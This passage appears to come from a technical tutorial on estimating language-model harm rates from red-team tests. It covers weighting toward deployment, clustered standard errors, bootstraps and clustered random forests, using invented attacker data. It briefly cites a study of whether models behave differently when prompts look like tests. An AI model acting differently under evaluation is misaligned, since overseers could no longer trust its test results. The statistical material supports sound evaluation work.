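Weighting cannot correct for deployment inputs that the test does not contain. For those inputs, the ratio Q/P has a zero in the denominator, and there are no labels to weight. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* makes the related point that clipping stabilizes the weights but does not create overlap between the populations.

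Suppose that 5% of deployment prompts concern a third topic, C, which no attacker tried, and that B's share is 93%. Topics A and B contribute 0.02 × 20% + 0.93 × 2% = 2.26 percentage points. Topic C could contribute anything from 0 to 5 points, so the deployment rate could be anywhere from 2.26% to 7.26%, even before sampling error. Normalising the weights would hide this uncertainty by giving a single estimate of 2.26/0.95, or 2.38%, which assumes that C is as risky as the weighted average of A and B. Before normalisation, the mean of the correct weights would be 0.95 instead of 1, which is one reason to check the mean before dividing by it.

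Coarse strata can hide the same gap. The invented test has 200 prompts on medication, but perhaps none about doses for infants. Weighting by topic would then apply the harm rate from the other medication prompts to infant doses. This counts as missing overlap if X is detailed enough to separate infant doses from other medication prompts, and as a failure of the covariate shift assumption if X records only the topic.

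Prompts in published benchmarks can differ a lot from real queries. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that, by word frequencies, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The same was true with sentence embeddings, which are meant to capture meaning as well as vocabulary. With embeddings, similarity was 0.19 among benchmark prompts and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real queries.

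Kaur also measured distances between whole distributions. AdvBench and HarmBench were 0.014 to 0.022 apart, and each was 0.014 to 0.020 from the real queries. By this measure, the two benchmarks are about as far from each other as from the real queries, and pooling them would not produce a distribution close to deployment.

None of these numbers is a density ratio, so an evaluator can't turn them into weights. A low average similarity could mean that the benchmark prompts are unlike what users ask, or that they cover only a small part of it. In the second case, an evaluator could weight the test prompts to match that part, but the rest of deployment would remain untested. A classifier trained to distinguish test prompts from real ones would be more informative, because it would show which real prompts have no counterpart in the test set.

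Kaur describes deployment as a mixture of the real queries, misuse-like requests and deliberate attacks, including disguised and multilingual ones. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, so for that part of Q an outside evaluator currently has neither the shares nor a sample of prompts from which to estimate them.

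## Standard errors for weighted, clustered results

The estimate of 2.36% comes from 40 particular attackers, and another 40 would have given a different number. The standard error measures how much the estimate varies from one such draw to the next. For weighted, clustered results, the usual calculation starts from cluster totals. For each response, the evaluator subtracts the overall estimate from the label and multiplies by the target weight, then adds up the results for each attacker. Squaring the 40 totals, adding the squares and dividing by the squared sum of the weights gives the cluster-robust variance:

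Ti = Σj wij (Yij − R̂)

variance = Σi Ti² / (Σ w)²

Here R̂ is the weighted estimate, and the standard error is the square root of the variance. The calculation doesn't require a value for ρ because it allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster, provided that different clusters are uncorrelated (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, *Cluster-Robust Inference*, 2022).

Suppose every attacker in the invented data got four harmful responses on topic A. An attacker's total is then 4.9b − 0.49, where b is that attacker's number of harmful responses on topic B. The standard error depends on how the four harmful responses on topic B are spread across attackers.

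| Harmful B responses | Sum of squared totals | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Four attackers, one each | 86 | 0.93 |
| Two attackers, two each | 182 | 1.35 |
| One attacker, all four | 375 | 1.94 |

In every row, the estimate is 2.36% and a formula that treats the prompts as independent gives a standard error of 0.97 points. Clustering can change the true standard error because squaring a total produces the square of each term plus the product of every pair of terms. These products average zero if results are independent, but more than zero if one harmful response makes another from the same attacker more likely.

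A cluster of 25 results has 25 squares but 600 products (25 × 24, counting each pair in both orders), so even a small correlation can matter in a large cluster. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an extreme case, from a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For one pair of models, the differences in score had an intracluster correlation of only 0.0002 within subjects, yet the variance rose by an estimated 19%. (By the sampling rule of Abadie and colleagues, the subjects would not be clusters at all if the benchmark covers every subject of interest.)

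Social scientists had long used clustered standard errors when Miller recommended them for language model evaluations in 2024. His formula is the one above with every weight equal to 1, rearranged as the ordinary variance plus the sum over pairs. With equal weights and n results in every cluster, clustering multiplies the variance by

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column below gives the ρ implied by the design effect and the average cluster size.

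| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports an even wider range of ρ. For a small maths model, the correlation between variants of one problem template was about 0.74. Across 129 systems tested on coding tasks, the median share of variance between software repositories was 0.034. An evaluator therefore can't take ρ from a different kind of test.

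### Combining weights and clusters

The cluster totals give a standard error but don't explain its size or help in planning a test. For both purposes, suppose that each of I attackers writes n prompts, with inputs drawn independently from P. The evaluator estimates the harm rate in each stratum separately and combines the rates using the deployment shares. The error in the estimate is then approximately the average of w × (Y − m) over all I × n results.

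Let σ be the standard deviation of a label at its input, which is √(m(1 − m)). Each result contributes w²σ² to the variance of its cluster's total, or E[w²σ²] on average. Two results from the same attacker have covariance ρσjσk, so with their weights they contribute ρ × wjσj × wkσk. Because the two inputs are independent, this averages ρ(E[wσ])². Each cluster has n results and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and different clusters are uncorrelated. Adding up the I clusters and dividing by (In)² gives

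variance = (1/In) × { E[w²σ²] + (n − 1)ρ(E[wσ])² }

In the invented data, σ is 0.4 on topic A and 0.14 on topic B, so E[w²σ²] is 0.0942 and E[wσ] is 0.1452. The first term alone gives the standard error for independent prompts, 0.97 percentage points. Adding the second, with ρ = 0.2, gives 1.40. This is slightly too high for this design because the formula allows the number of B prompts to vary between attackers. With an average of five, there are on average 24 ordered pairs of B prompts per attacker, but here every attacker wrote exactly five, which makes 20 pairs. Using the actual pair counts, the standard error is 1.34 percentage points.

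A common shortcut in survey work, also due to Kish, multiplies a design effect for the weights by a design effect for the clusters. *weightflow* (2026), which describes a software package for survey weighting, gives the design effect for the weights as 1 plus their squared coefficient of variation. Here that is 4.8, the factor that reduces 1,000 results to an effective sample size of 208. The design effect for the clusters is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8, and the product is 27.9. For 1,000 independent, equally weighted results and a rate of 2.36%, the standard error would be 0.48 points. Multiplying the variance by 27.9 raises the standard error to 2.53 points, nearly twice the correct 1.34.

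The product goes wrong because the weights vary within each attacker's prompts. If σ were the same for all prompts, the formula above would reduce to

variance = (σ²/In) × { E[w²] + (n − 1)ρ }

E[w²] is Kish's design effect for the weights, since the weights average 1. The clustering term is added to it, which gives 9.6 here instead of 27.9. The heavily weighted prompts are few in each cluster: an attacker's five B prompts carry 98% of that attacker's weight, so the cluster behaves almost like a cluster of five. A design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 is much closer to the truth than 5.8. (The exact ratio of the clustered variance to the independent one is 1.9.)

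Multiplying works when all of an attacker's prompts have the same weight. Suppose that 8 attackers had written all 200 B prompts, 25 each, and the other 32 had written only A prompts. The numbers of prompts and attackers would be the same as before, but the standard error would be 2.34 points, close to the result from multiplying. The remaining gap comes from the unequal σ. Kish's formula for the weights assumes that labels are equally variable. *balance* (2023), which describes another weighting package, points out that the formula also assumes uncorrelated labels and weights that are known constants unrelated to the outcome. In the invented data, the labels are correlated and the weights are highest where harm is rarest.

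The formula also shows that a larger budget would reduce the standard error more if spent on additional attackers than on additional prompts per attacker. Doubling the number of prompts per attacker would lower the standard error from 1.40 to 1.23 points, while doubling the number of attackers would lower it to 0.99. With 40 attackers, the standard error cannot fall below about 1.03, however many prompts each one writes. Qiu measured this trade-off on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each maths problem. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.24 when each draw contained 10 variants of each of 10 templates.

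### Intervals from few clusters

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Treating the prompts as independent gives 0.5% to 4.3%. The clustered standard error gives −0.3% to 5.0%, but a harm rate cannot be negative. The interval assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed, but an estimate that depends mainly on four harmful responses has a skewed distribution. Cutting the interval off at zero would not make its upper limit more reliable. Exact and Bayesian methods for rare events avoid negative limits.

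Statisticians judge an interval method by its coverage, the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with clustered yes/no results. ("CLT" is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) They drew 100 true success rates and generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. In the small data sets, both Miller's clustered interval and the ordinary one contained the true rate too rarely. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian interval from a model with clusters had the right coverage at every size. The same model had generated the data, which favored this interval, but its coverage stayed close to the target when they changed the distribution of true rates.

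Qiu's results come from real model outputs. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for scores on 100 GSM-Symbolic problems. The cluster bootstrap resamples whole templates.

| Templates × variants | Ordinary interval | Cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 51% | 85% |

The templates came from three difficulty levels, so ten templates meant only three or four per level. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the bootstrap's coverage fell from 91% with eight repositories to 53% with two and 0% with one. With a single cluster, every resample gives the same estimate, so the interval shrinks to a point. The ordinary interval still had 83% coverage in that case, so a cluster method can do worse than ignoring clustering when there are very few clusters.

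*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters from the economists Cameron and Miller. The paper adds that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. With target weights, the total number of clusters can be misleading. If 8 of the 40 attackers wrote all the B prompts, the estimate would depend almost entirely on those 8.

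The simplest remedy is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. The multiplier is 2.02 for 40 clusters and 2.26 for 10. If the B prompts came from 8 attackers, the cautious choice would be 2.36, from 7 degrees of freedom. Bowyer and colleagues note that the t-interval is not exact for yes/no labels, because the estimated variance of the labels depends on their mean. When they compared two models on very small data sets, the t-intervals for the difference had better coverage than the usual intervals, but some were more than 100 percentage points wide.

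A second remedy is to multiply the variance by I/(I − 1). Each attacker's results pull the overall estimate towards themselves, which makes the totals Ti slightly too small, and the multiplication corrects for this when the clusters are equal. In the invented data, it raises the standard error from 1.34 to 1.36, and with the t multiplier the interval becomes −0.4% to 5.1%.

A single correction factor is not enough when clusters are unequal, because the largest ones influence the estimate most. MacKinnon and colleagues describe two estimators, CV2 and CV3, that enlarge each cluster's total according to its influence. CV3 is a jackknife, in which the evaluator leaves out one attacker at a time, recomputes the estimate, adds up the squared changes and multiplies by (I − 1)/I. In simulations it has typically given the most reliable tests, though some were too cautious. For the invented data it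 gives the same 1.36 as the simple factor, because all the attackers wrote the same mixture of prompts. CV3 would matter more for data as uneven as those of Ganguli and colleagues.

Economists also use the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every input and creates artificial data by randomly flipping the signs of whole clusters' residuals. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023) combined it with the jackknife in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, and found the new versions much more reliable than older methods when clusters are few or very unequal. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) warns that the classic version still performs worse in those conditions, and is unreliable in experiments where very few clusters received the treatment. It would probably also be unreliable for a red team in which only three or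 four people wrote B prompts.

In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) adjusts the sample size instead. Her simulated data had between 5 and 50 people, a true rate of 90% and an intracluster correlation of about 0.1. With roughly 30 texts per person, intervals that ignored the clustering covered the true rate only about 65% of the time. Anglin calculated an effective sample size from the clustered variance, reduced it further to reflect the t-distribution, and put it into the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula, both of which are designed for proportions near 0 or 1. With 20 people, the Agresti–Coull intervals had 94.7% coverage with the t adjustment and 93.0% without it.

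The invented data have a rate of 2.36% and a standard error of 1.34 points, so the effective sample size is about 127. The t adjustment lowers it to 120, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.8% to 6.9%. Unlike the usual interval, this one stays above zero and extends further above the estimate than below it. Anglin did not test target weights or rates as low as 2%, so the interval's coverage here is uncertain.

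All of these methods estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the test. An evaluator with very few clusters can instead take ρ from earlier results on the same kind of test. Qiu estimated ρ on separate pilot data and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Coverage on the designs with few sources rose to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench Verified. With target weights, the widening factor should come from the variance formula above, because 1 + (n − 1)ρ would be far too large for the invented data.

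The correction worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10, and the pilot estimates of ρ ranged from 0 to 0.61. Evaluators who report the share of prompts with at least one harmful response therefore have reason to be wary of a borrowed ρ.

### Resampling whole attackers

A bootstrap approximates repeating the study by drawing new samples from the existing data. The cluster version draws 40 attackers with replacement, keeps all 25 results for each, recomputes the weighted estimate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of these estimates is the standard error, and their middle 95% gives a percentile interval. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that resamples clusters of evaluation results. Resampling single responses instead would lose the correlation within clusters.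 In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which put 120 prompts to four language models five times each, intervals from resampling responses were about a third too narrow.

If a bootstrap resample includes the same attacker twice, the two copies should count as separate clusters. This doesn't affect a weighted average, but it matters if the evaluator fits a model that uses the attackers' identities. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, gave each copy a new identifier for this reason. The study had only 20 clusters, and harmful compliance was so rare that it nearly disappeared in a few resamples, which made the estimated standard errors unstable. The p-value for one effect on harm rose from 0.025 under the usual formula to 0.18 under the bootstrap, even though the effect had the same sign in 99.5%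 of the resamples.

The invented data have the same weakness. If two attackers got all four harmful B responses, 13% of resamples would include neither attacker. The estimate in those resamples would be about 0.4%, all from topic A, so this would also be the lower end of the 95% percentile interval. If one attacker got all four, 36% of resamples would contain no harmful B response. Bootstrap estimates cannot be negative, but resampling adds no information about kinds of attacker that the test never included.

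One of two changes Anglin tried for small samples adds an imaginary person with one success and one failure, so that an event absent from the real data can still appear. With target weights, the imaginary results would need weights too. Adding two imaginary B responses, one of them harmful, would raise the estimate in our invented example from 2.36% to 2.83%, which is a large shift.

The second change is to draw people first, then draw texts at random from each person's texts. With 20 people, about 30 texts each, and the imaginary person included, this hierarchical bootstrap had 94.7% coverage, compared with 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap. With about three texts per person, its intervals were too wide. The second draw counts some variation twice, because the differences between people's results already include random variation from each person's texts. This excess offsets the usual underestimate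 of variance when there are few clusters, but it grows as clusters get smaller. With five B prompts per attacker and ρ = 0.2, it would add about a third to the estimated variance of the B rate.

If attackers choose their own topics, the shares of A and B vary between bootstrap resamples, so the evaluator should recompute the weights, w = Q/P, in each one. This makes no difference in the original invented data, because every attacker has the same mixture of A and B. If a classifier produced the weights, the evaluator should retrain it in every resample. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranked language models by their research proposals, similarly resampled 200 groups of related comparisons and refitted its ranking model each time. Its intervals were 11% to 27% wider than those from resampling single comparisons.

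Deployment logs are also a sample, so each round of the bootstrap should resample them too, by user if possible. If the 2% share for topic A came from 1,000 independent conversations, its standard error would be 0.44 percentage points. This would contribute 0.08 points of uncertainty to the harm rate (0.18 × 0.44), which is negligible when combined with the 1.34 points from the attackers, but classifier weights can vary far more.

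### Results that share attackers and seeds

When attackers share a sample of seed prompts, the standard error has to allow for both sets of clusters. Two-way clustering does this by calculating the cluster-robust variance three times and combining the answers:

variance = V(attackers) + V(seeds) − V(attacker–seed combinations)

The first term covers pairs of results with the same attacker, and the second covers pairs with the same seed. Both terms count pairs that share an attacker and a seed, so the third term subtracts the duplicates. In small samples the resulting variance estimate can be negative, and leaving out the subtraction is a cautious way to avoid this.

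Suppose all 40 attackers had used the same 25 seeds, 20 on topic A and 5 on topic B. Clustering by attacker would still give a standard error of 1.34 points. But if results from different attackers on the same seed had a correlation of only 0.05, the true standard error would be 1.91 points. The five B seeds alone would account for about 1.37 points, which hiring more attackers would not reduce. This component is also hard to estimate because the evaluator has only five B seeds to compare.

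A bootstrap for this design would resample attackers and seeds separately and use the results for the combinations drawn. Researchers often use a less complete method. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), for example, had results from 53 "runners" on a shared set of cases. It resampled the runners and then the cases within each runner, and notes that this corrects for the main source of dependence but is not a full two-way resample.

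Shared prompts increase the uncertainty of an overall rate but reduce the uncertainty of a comparison between models. In *Who Gets Named*, responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, and the design effect of 5.90 reduced 2,400 responses to an effective sample size of 407 for the overall rate. Because every model answered every prompt, a prompt's difficulty largely cancels out in the difference between two models. Applying the same design effect to that difference would overstate its uncertainty.

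## Should correlation change the weights? The published result

Cluster-robust standard errors measure how much correlation adds to an estimate's variance, without changing the estimate. An evaluator can also use the correlation to improve the estimate, through correlation weights. The evaluator must then decide whether the same weights will work for every target distribution Q or must change with Q.

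With independent data, a flexible, correctly specified model is well known to need no adjustment for the target. Young and Bühlmann (2026) showed in *Clustered random forests with correlated data for optimal estimation and inference* that such a model can need adjustment when the data are clustered. Their result concerns the whole curve m(x) rather than one average of it.

### Independent data

A parametric model has a fixed form and a few unknown coefficients, such as the slope and intercept of a line. It is well specified if some choice of coefficients reproduces the true m(x), and misspecified otherwise.

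In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) studied misspecified models. Such a model cannot fit well everywhere, so the analyst must choose where the fit matters most. Shimodaira did this by weighting each observation's contribution to the log-likelihood, the usual measure of fit. In large samples, the best weight is the density ratio, w = Q/P.

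Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, reached the opposite conclusion for well-specified models. They proved that ordinary maximum likelihood, with no weights and no data from the target, has the smallest worst-case error on the target that any method can achieve, up to a constant factor. The choice of method therefore doesn't depend on the target, although the error is larger if predictions there depend on coefficients that are hard to estimate from the test inputs. They also showed that weighting needs more data when the model is well-specified, and their guarantee for weighting requires w to have an upper limit.

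The invented red-team data illustrate both results. A model with one harm rate for both topics is misspecified. It gives 16.4% without weights and 2.36% with them, and only the second is right for deployment. A model with a separate rate for each topic is well specified. Every B result has the same weight, 4.9, so the weight cancels and the fitted rate for B is (4.9 × 4)/(4.9 × 200) = 2%, the same as without weights. The evaluator needs the deployment shares only to combine the two rates into one.

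If the two topics had the same harm rate, the one-rate model would be correct, and the weighted and unweighted fits would both be right on average. But the weighted fit would be only as precise as an unweighted average of 208 results, instead of 1,000. The averaging method of Zhang and colleagues chooses the strength of the weighting from the data. When the model is correct, the method settles near no weighting as the sample grows.

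Flexible models extend the example with separate topics to inputs that vary continuously. A decision tree divides the inputs into small regions, called leaves, and predicts the average label in each. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each built from a different random part of the data. Adding target weights to a leaf changes its average to

Σ wY / Σ w

where both sums cover the results in that leaf. As the data grow, the leaves shrink, and w becomes nearly constant inside each one. It then cancels, just as 4.9 did. Young and Bühlmann point out that this makes the weights irrelevant to a large forest, provided that m is smooth, meaning that a small change in the input can change m only a little.

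The cancellation works because each leaf's value depends only on results inside the leaf. Correlation weights remove that property.

### Leaf values that use the whole cluster

An ordinary tree sets the leaf values to minimise the sum of squared residuals, where a residual is a label minus the value of its leaf. Young and Bühlmann's clustered tree adds products of residuals from the same cluster. For a cluster with two residuals, r₁ and r₂, the contribution to the sum is

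r₁² + r₂² − 2λr₁r₂

Here λ is the working correlation chosen by the analyst, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary tree. When λ is positive, two residuals with the same sign are penalized less than two with opposite signs, because a shared source would tend to push both labels in the same direction. For larger clusters, the weights come from inverting a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and λ everywhere else. Young and Bühlmann also describe a version where the correlation decreases with distance, as λ, λ², λ³ and so on, which might suit successive turns in a conversation.

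Minimising the sum gives a simple rule when the two results fall in different leaves. The value of a leaf is the average, over the results in it, of

label − λ × (partner's residual)

Suppose the labels are harm scores out of 100, λ is 0.5, and an attacker's other response scored 4 points above the value of its own leaf. This attacker is probably more skilled than most, so the tree subtracts 2 points from the score of the current response. If the other response had scored below its leaf value, the tree would add points. These adjustments average out to about zero across attackers, so they introduce no bias, as long as an attacker's other prompts carry no information about the expected label for the current one. They also remove some of the variation from having drawn these particular attackers.

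To build each tree, the algorithm divides the sampled clusters into three groups. It uses one group to choose the leaf boundaries, another to estimate λ and the last to calculate the leaf values. Each cluster goes entirely into one group, so no attacker's results influence more than one of these steps.

### Why the target matters

Suppose that the standard deviation of a label, σ(x), varies with the input, while ρ is the same for every pair. In a cluster of two, the partner's input is an independent draw from P. The adjusted label at x then has variance

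σ(x)² + λ²E[σ²] − 2λρσ(x)E[σ]

The term σ(x)² is the label's own noise. The term λ²E[σ²] is noise that comes in with the partner's residual, and its size depends on how noisy labels are across the whole test distribution. The last term is the shared variation that the subtraction removes. The variance is smallest when

λ = ρσ(x)E[σ] / E[σ²]

The best λ for an input x is proportional to σ(x), so it is larger for inputs with noisier labels. For a target distribution Q, the average of σ over Q replaces σ(x) in this formula, so the best λ depends on the target.

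For example, suppose half the test inputs are "quiet", with σ = 1, and half are "noisy", with σ = 5. Then E[σ] is 3 and E[σ²] is 13. With ρ = 0.5, the variances are as follows.

| Choice of λ | λ | Variance at quiet inputs | Variance at noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the correlation | 0 | 1.00 | 25.0 |
| Best for quiet inputs | 0.12 | 0.83 | 23.4 |
| Best for the test distribution | 0.35 | 1.52 | 21.4 |
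| Best for noisy inputs | 0.58 | 3.60 | 20.7 |

The λ that is best over the whole test distribution, 0.35, makes estimates at quiet inputs 52% more variable than ignoring the correlation. This is because half of the quiet inputs have a noisy partner, whose residual has a standard deviation of 5, and 0.35 times that residual adds more noise than it removes. The best λ for noisy inputs is 0.58, which is higher than the true correlation, ρ = 0.5, so knowing ρ exactly would still not give an analyst the right λ for either group.

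The variance at any input is a parabola in λ. It falls from its value at λ = 0 to a minimum at the best λ for that input, then rises back to its starting value at twice that λ. Any larger λ gives a higher variance than ignoring the correlation. For clusters of two, a λ tuned to the test distribution is this large wherever σ(x) is less than half its average over P.

### The theorem and its proof

Young and Bühlmann judge a forest by its mean squared prediction error, the squared gap between the estimated and true curves, averaged over Q. Their first theorem gives an upper limit on this error, made up of a bias term and a variance term. The variance term is proportional to V_Q(λ), the variance of a single tree's predictions, averaged over Q and multiplied by the leaf size. The limit on the bias is the same for every λ in the permitted range, so they look for the λ that minimises V_Q(λ).

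Their Theorem 2 is about the cost of using a λ tuned to the wrong target. Take any correlation ρ between 0 and 1, however small, and any factor κ, however large. Then there is a distribution of test data in which labels from the same cluster have correlation ρ, and there are two targets, Q₁ and Q₂, for which

V_Q₁(best λ for Q₂) / V_Q₁(best λ for Q₁) ≥ κ

once the number of clusters is large enough.

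The theorem covers one-dimensional inputs and weights that use the same λ for every pair in a cluster. The clusters must be independent, and each split in a tree must leave at least a fixed fraction of the data on both sides. The number of results per leaf must grow with the sample size, but slowly enough for the leaves to keep shrinking. The curve m and the covariances must be smooth, and the density of test inputs must stay above a positive minimum over the whole range. The problem can therefore occur even when the curve is smooth and the test covers the full range of target inputs.

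Q₂ can be the test distribution itself. Cross-validation on the labelled data would then find the λ that is best for Q₂, so cross-validation can perform arbitrarily badly on a different target. Q₁ can also be a single input, which matters for a confidence interval for m at one point.

The proof uses an example much like the one in the table above. Each cluster has two results, with inputs drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The labels are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on the left of the range and η on the right, and a straight ramp in between to keep it smooth. Q₁ is uniform over an interval in the part with the lower standard deviation, and Q₂ is uniform over an interval in the part with the higher one.

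Young and Bühlmann first show that the variance of a tree comes almost entirely from the labels, since the bias fades as the leaves shrink. With many results in each leaf, they can replace the random matrices in the least-squares formula with their expected values, which have a simple exact inverse. What remains, for a leaf with standard deviation σ, is proportional to

2σ² + λ²(1 + η²) − 2λρσ(1 + η)

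This is twice the earlier variance formula, with E[σ] = (1 + η)/2 and E[σ²] = (1 + η²)/2. The best λ is ρ(1 + η)/(1 + η²) for Q₁ and η times as large for Q₂. Using the best λ for Q₂ on the target Q₁ multiplies the variance by

[2(1 + η²) + η(η − 2)(1 + η)²ρ²] / [2(1 + η²) − (1 + η)²ρ²]

For large η this is roughly 1 + ρ²η²/2, which has no upper limit. (The two averages are exact only if the standard deviation jumps from 1 to η halfway along the range. The ramp changes the constants, but the noisy part still contributes a multiple of η² to E[σ²], so the conclusion survives.)

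The formula also shows how unequal the noise must be for a large loss. With ρ = 0.2, the variance rises by 4% if the noisy labels have twice the standard deviation of the quiet ones, and by 46% if they have five times. It triples when the ratio of standard deviations is ten, and grows tenfold when the ratio is about 21. The loss can therefore be arbitrarily large only if the noise is arbitrarily unequal. The theorem proves that bad cases exist, and an analyst who knows roughly how much the noise varies can work out whether a particular data set could be one.

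### Tuning λ to the target

In practice the analyst doesn't know σ(x) or ρ. Young and Bühlmann's solution is to estimate V_Q(λ) directly from the residuals and choose the λ that makes it smallest:

loss(λ) = Σ (share of Q in the leaf) × (estimated variance of the leaf's value under λ)

The sum runs over all leaves. The algorithm first computes residuals from ordinary leaf averages. For each candidate λ, it then calculates how much each residual would influence each leaf's value and computes the cluster-robust variance from the weighted residuals.

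Q affects the calculation only through the share of its prompts that fall in each leaf. The evaluator can estimate those shares from a sample of deployment prompts without labelling any responses, and a few prompts are enough to define a target. Young and Bühlmann prove that the chosen λ approaches the best λ for Q as the amount of data grows, if V_Q has a clear minimum and the leaves are large compared with the clusters.

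Replacing the shares of Q with those of the labelled data gives a loss tuned to P, which cross-validation also targets. Earlier forests for clustered data, such as REEM, instead estimate the correlation by maximum likelihood, treating the labels as normally distributed with equal variances. Neither method uses the target distribution, Q.

### The simulation

Young and Bühlmann tested these choices on simulated data with 10,000 clusters of four results each. The inputs had a standard normal distribution, the true curve was tanh(x), and labels in the same cluster had a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation of a label was

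σ(x) = 1/4 + 1/(1 + e^(4x))

which falls from nearly 1.25 on the far left to 0.25 on the far right. The shifted target was uniform between 1 and 2, where σ is between 0.25 and 0.27. Its average over the labelled data is 0.75, so the target lies in the quiet part of the range.

All the forests used the same method for growing trees and differed only in how they set λ. The table gives mean squared prediction errors, in units of 10⁻⁴, averaged over 1,000 simulations.

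| How the forest set λ | Error over P (unshifted) | Error over Q (shifted) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the correlation (λ = 0) | 34.7 | 3.16 |
| Tuned to the distribution in the column heading | 17.1 | 1.10 |
| Tuned to the labelled data | 17.1 | 7.07 |
| Maximum likelihood | 17.2 | 7.06 |

All three ways of using the correlation halved the error on the unshifted distribution. On the shifted target, tuning λ to Q cut the error by 65%, but the other two methods more than doubled it. An analyst who compared the forests on held-out labelled data would have seen a large improvement and no sign that two of the methods increased the error on the target.

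The variance formula explains most of these numbers. In a cluster of four, the tree subtracts λ/(1 + 2λ) times the sum of the three partners' residuals, and the formula gains a term for the correlation among the partners. The best λ is then about 0.62 for P and 0.12 for Q. Compared with ignoring the correlation, tuning to the right distribution should multiply the error by 0.48 over P and 0.33 over Q. The measured ratios were 0.49 and 0.35. Using the λ for P on the target Q should multiply the error by 2.9, but the measured ratio was 2.2. Part of this gap arises because the best λ for P in the actual forests was about 0.55, and the formula gives 2.4 for that value.

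It also explains why maximum likelihood did almost exactly as badly as tuning to the labelled data. A likelihood that assumes equal variances estimates λ as the average covariance within clusters divided by the average variance, which equals ρE[σ]²/E[σ²]. The same λ minimises the error over P.

Two further experiments tuned λ to single inputs. One had 1,000 clusters of five, equal variances and a correlation pattern that the weights could not match exactly. With one input variable, using the correlation still reduced the mean squared error at the chosen input from 4.23 to 1.93 (in units of 10⁻³). With 49 irrelevant variables added, the error fell less, from 5.38 to 4.32. The 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time. The other experiment used immune cell counts from 369 people with HIV, with a median of six measurements each. For three example patients, the estimated variance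 of the prediction was 32%, 33% and 40% lower than with an ordinary forest, but there were no true values to check the predictions against.

### What drives the result

Correlation alone does not make the best weights depend on the target. If σ is the same everywhere, E[σ]² equals E[σ²], and the formula for the best λ reduces to ρ at every input. An analyst could estimate ρ once and use it for any Q.

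The general reason is the Gauss–Markov theorem, in its extended form for correlated data. If the weights are the inverse of the true covariance matrix, weighted least squares has the smallest variance of any linear unbiased estimator, simultaneously for every coefficient and every weighted sum of coefficients. In a tree with fixed leaves, the coefficients are the leaf values, so the true covariance gives the smallest variance in every leaf, whatever the share of Q in each.

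This remains true when the variances are unequal, provided that the weights take them into account. In a cluster of two, the tree would then subtract

ρ × σ(x)/σ(partner's input) × (partner's residual)

which scales down a noisy partner's residual before using it at a quiet input. The variance at x becomes σ(x)²(1 − ρ²). In the example with quiet and noisy inputs, that is 0.75 and 18.75, both lower than any single λ can achieve. In the simulation, the same calculation implies a 74% reduction in variance at every input, compared with the reductions of 51% over P and 65% over Q that Young and Bühlmann obtained by tuning λ.

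The published weights use a single λ and assume the same variance for every label. When the true covariance doesn't have that form, any λ suits some inputs better than others, and Q determines which inputs to favour. Theorem 2 covers only the best weights of this restricted form, so it does not show that the best possible weights depend on the target.

Young and Bühlmann present the dependence on Q as a key distinction between correlated and independent data. For forests, this distinction is real, but only when the covariance model is wrong. A wrong model of the variances causes no problem with independent data, because σ is nearly constant within a small leaf and cancels just as w does. With correlated data, the leaf's value also depends on results from distant inputs, where the noise may be very different.

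The problem can occur even when the variances are equal. Suppose an attacker's skill with weapons prompts carries over to other weapons prompts but hardly at all to medication prompts. The correlation then depends on the pair of inputs. With σ constant, the best λ at x in a cluster of two is the average correlation between x and a random partner, and that average may change with x.

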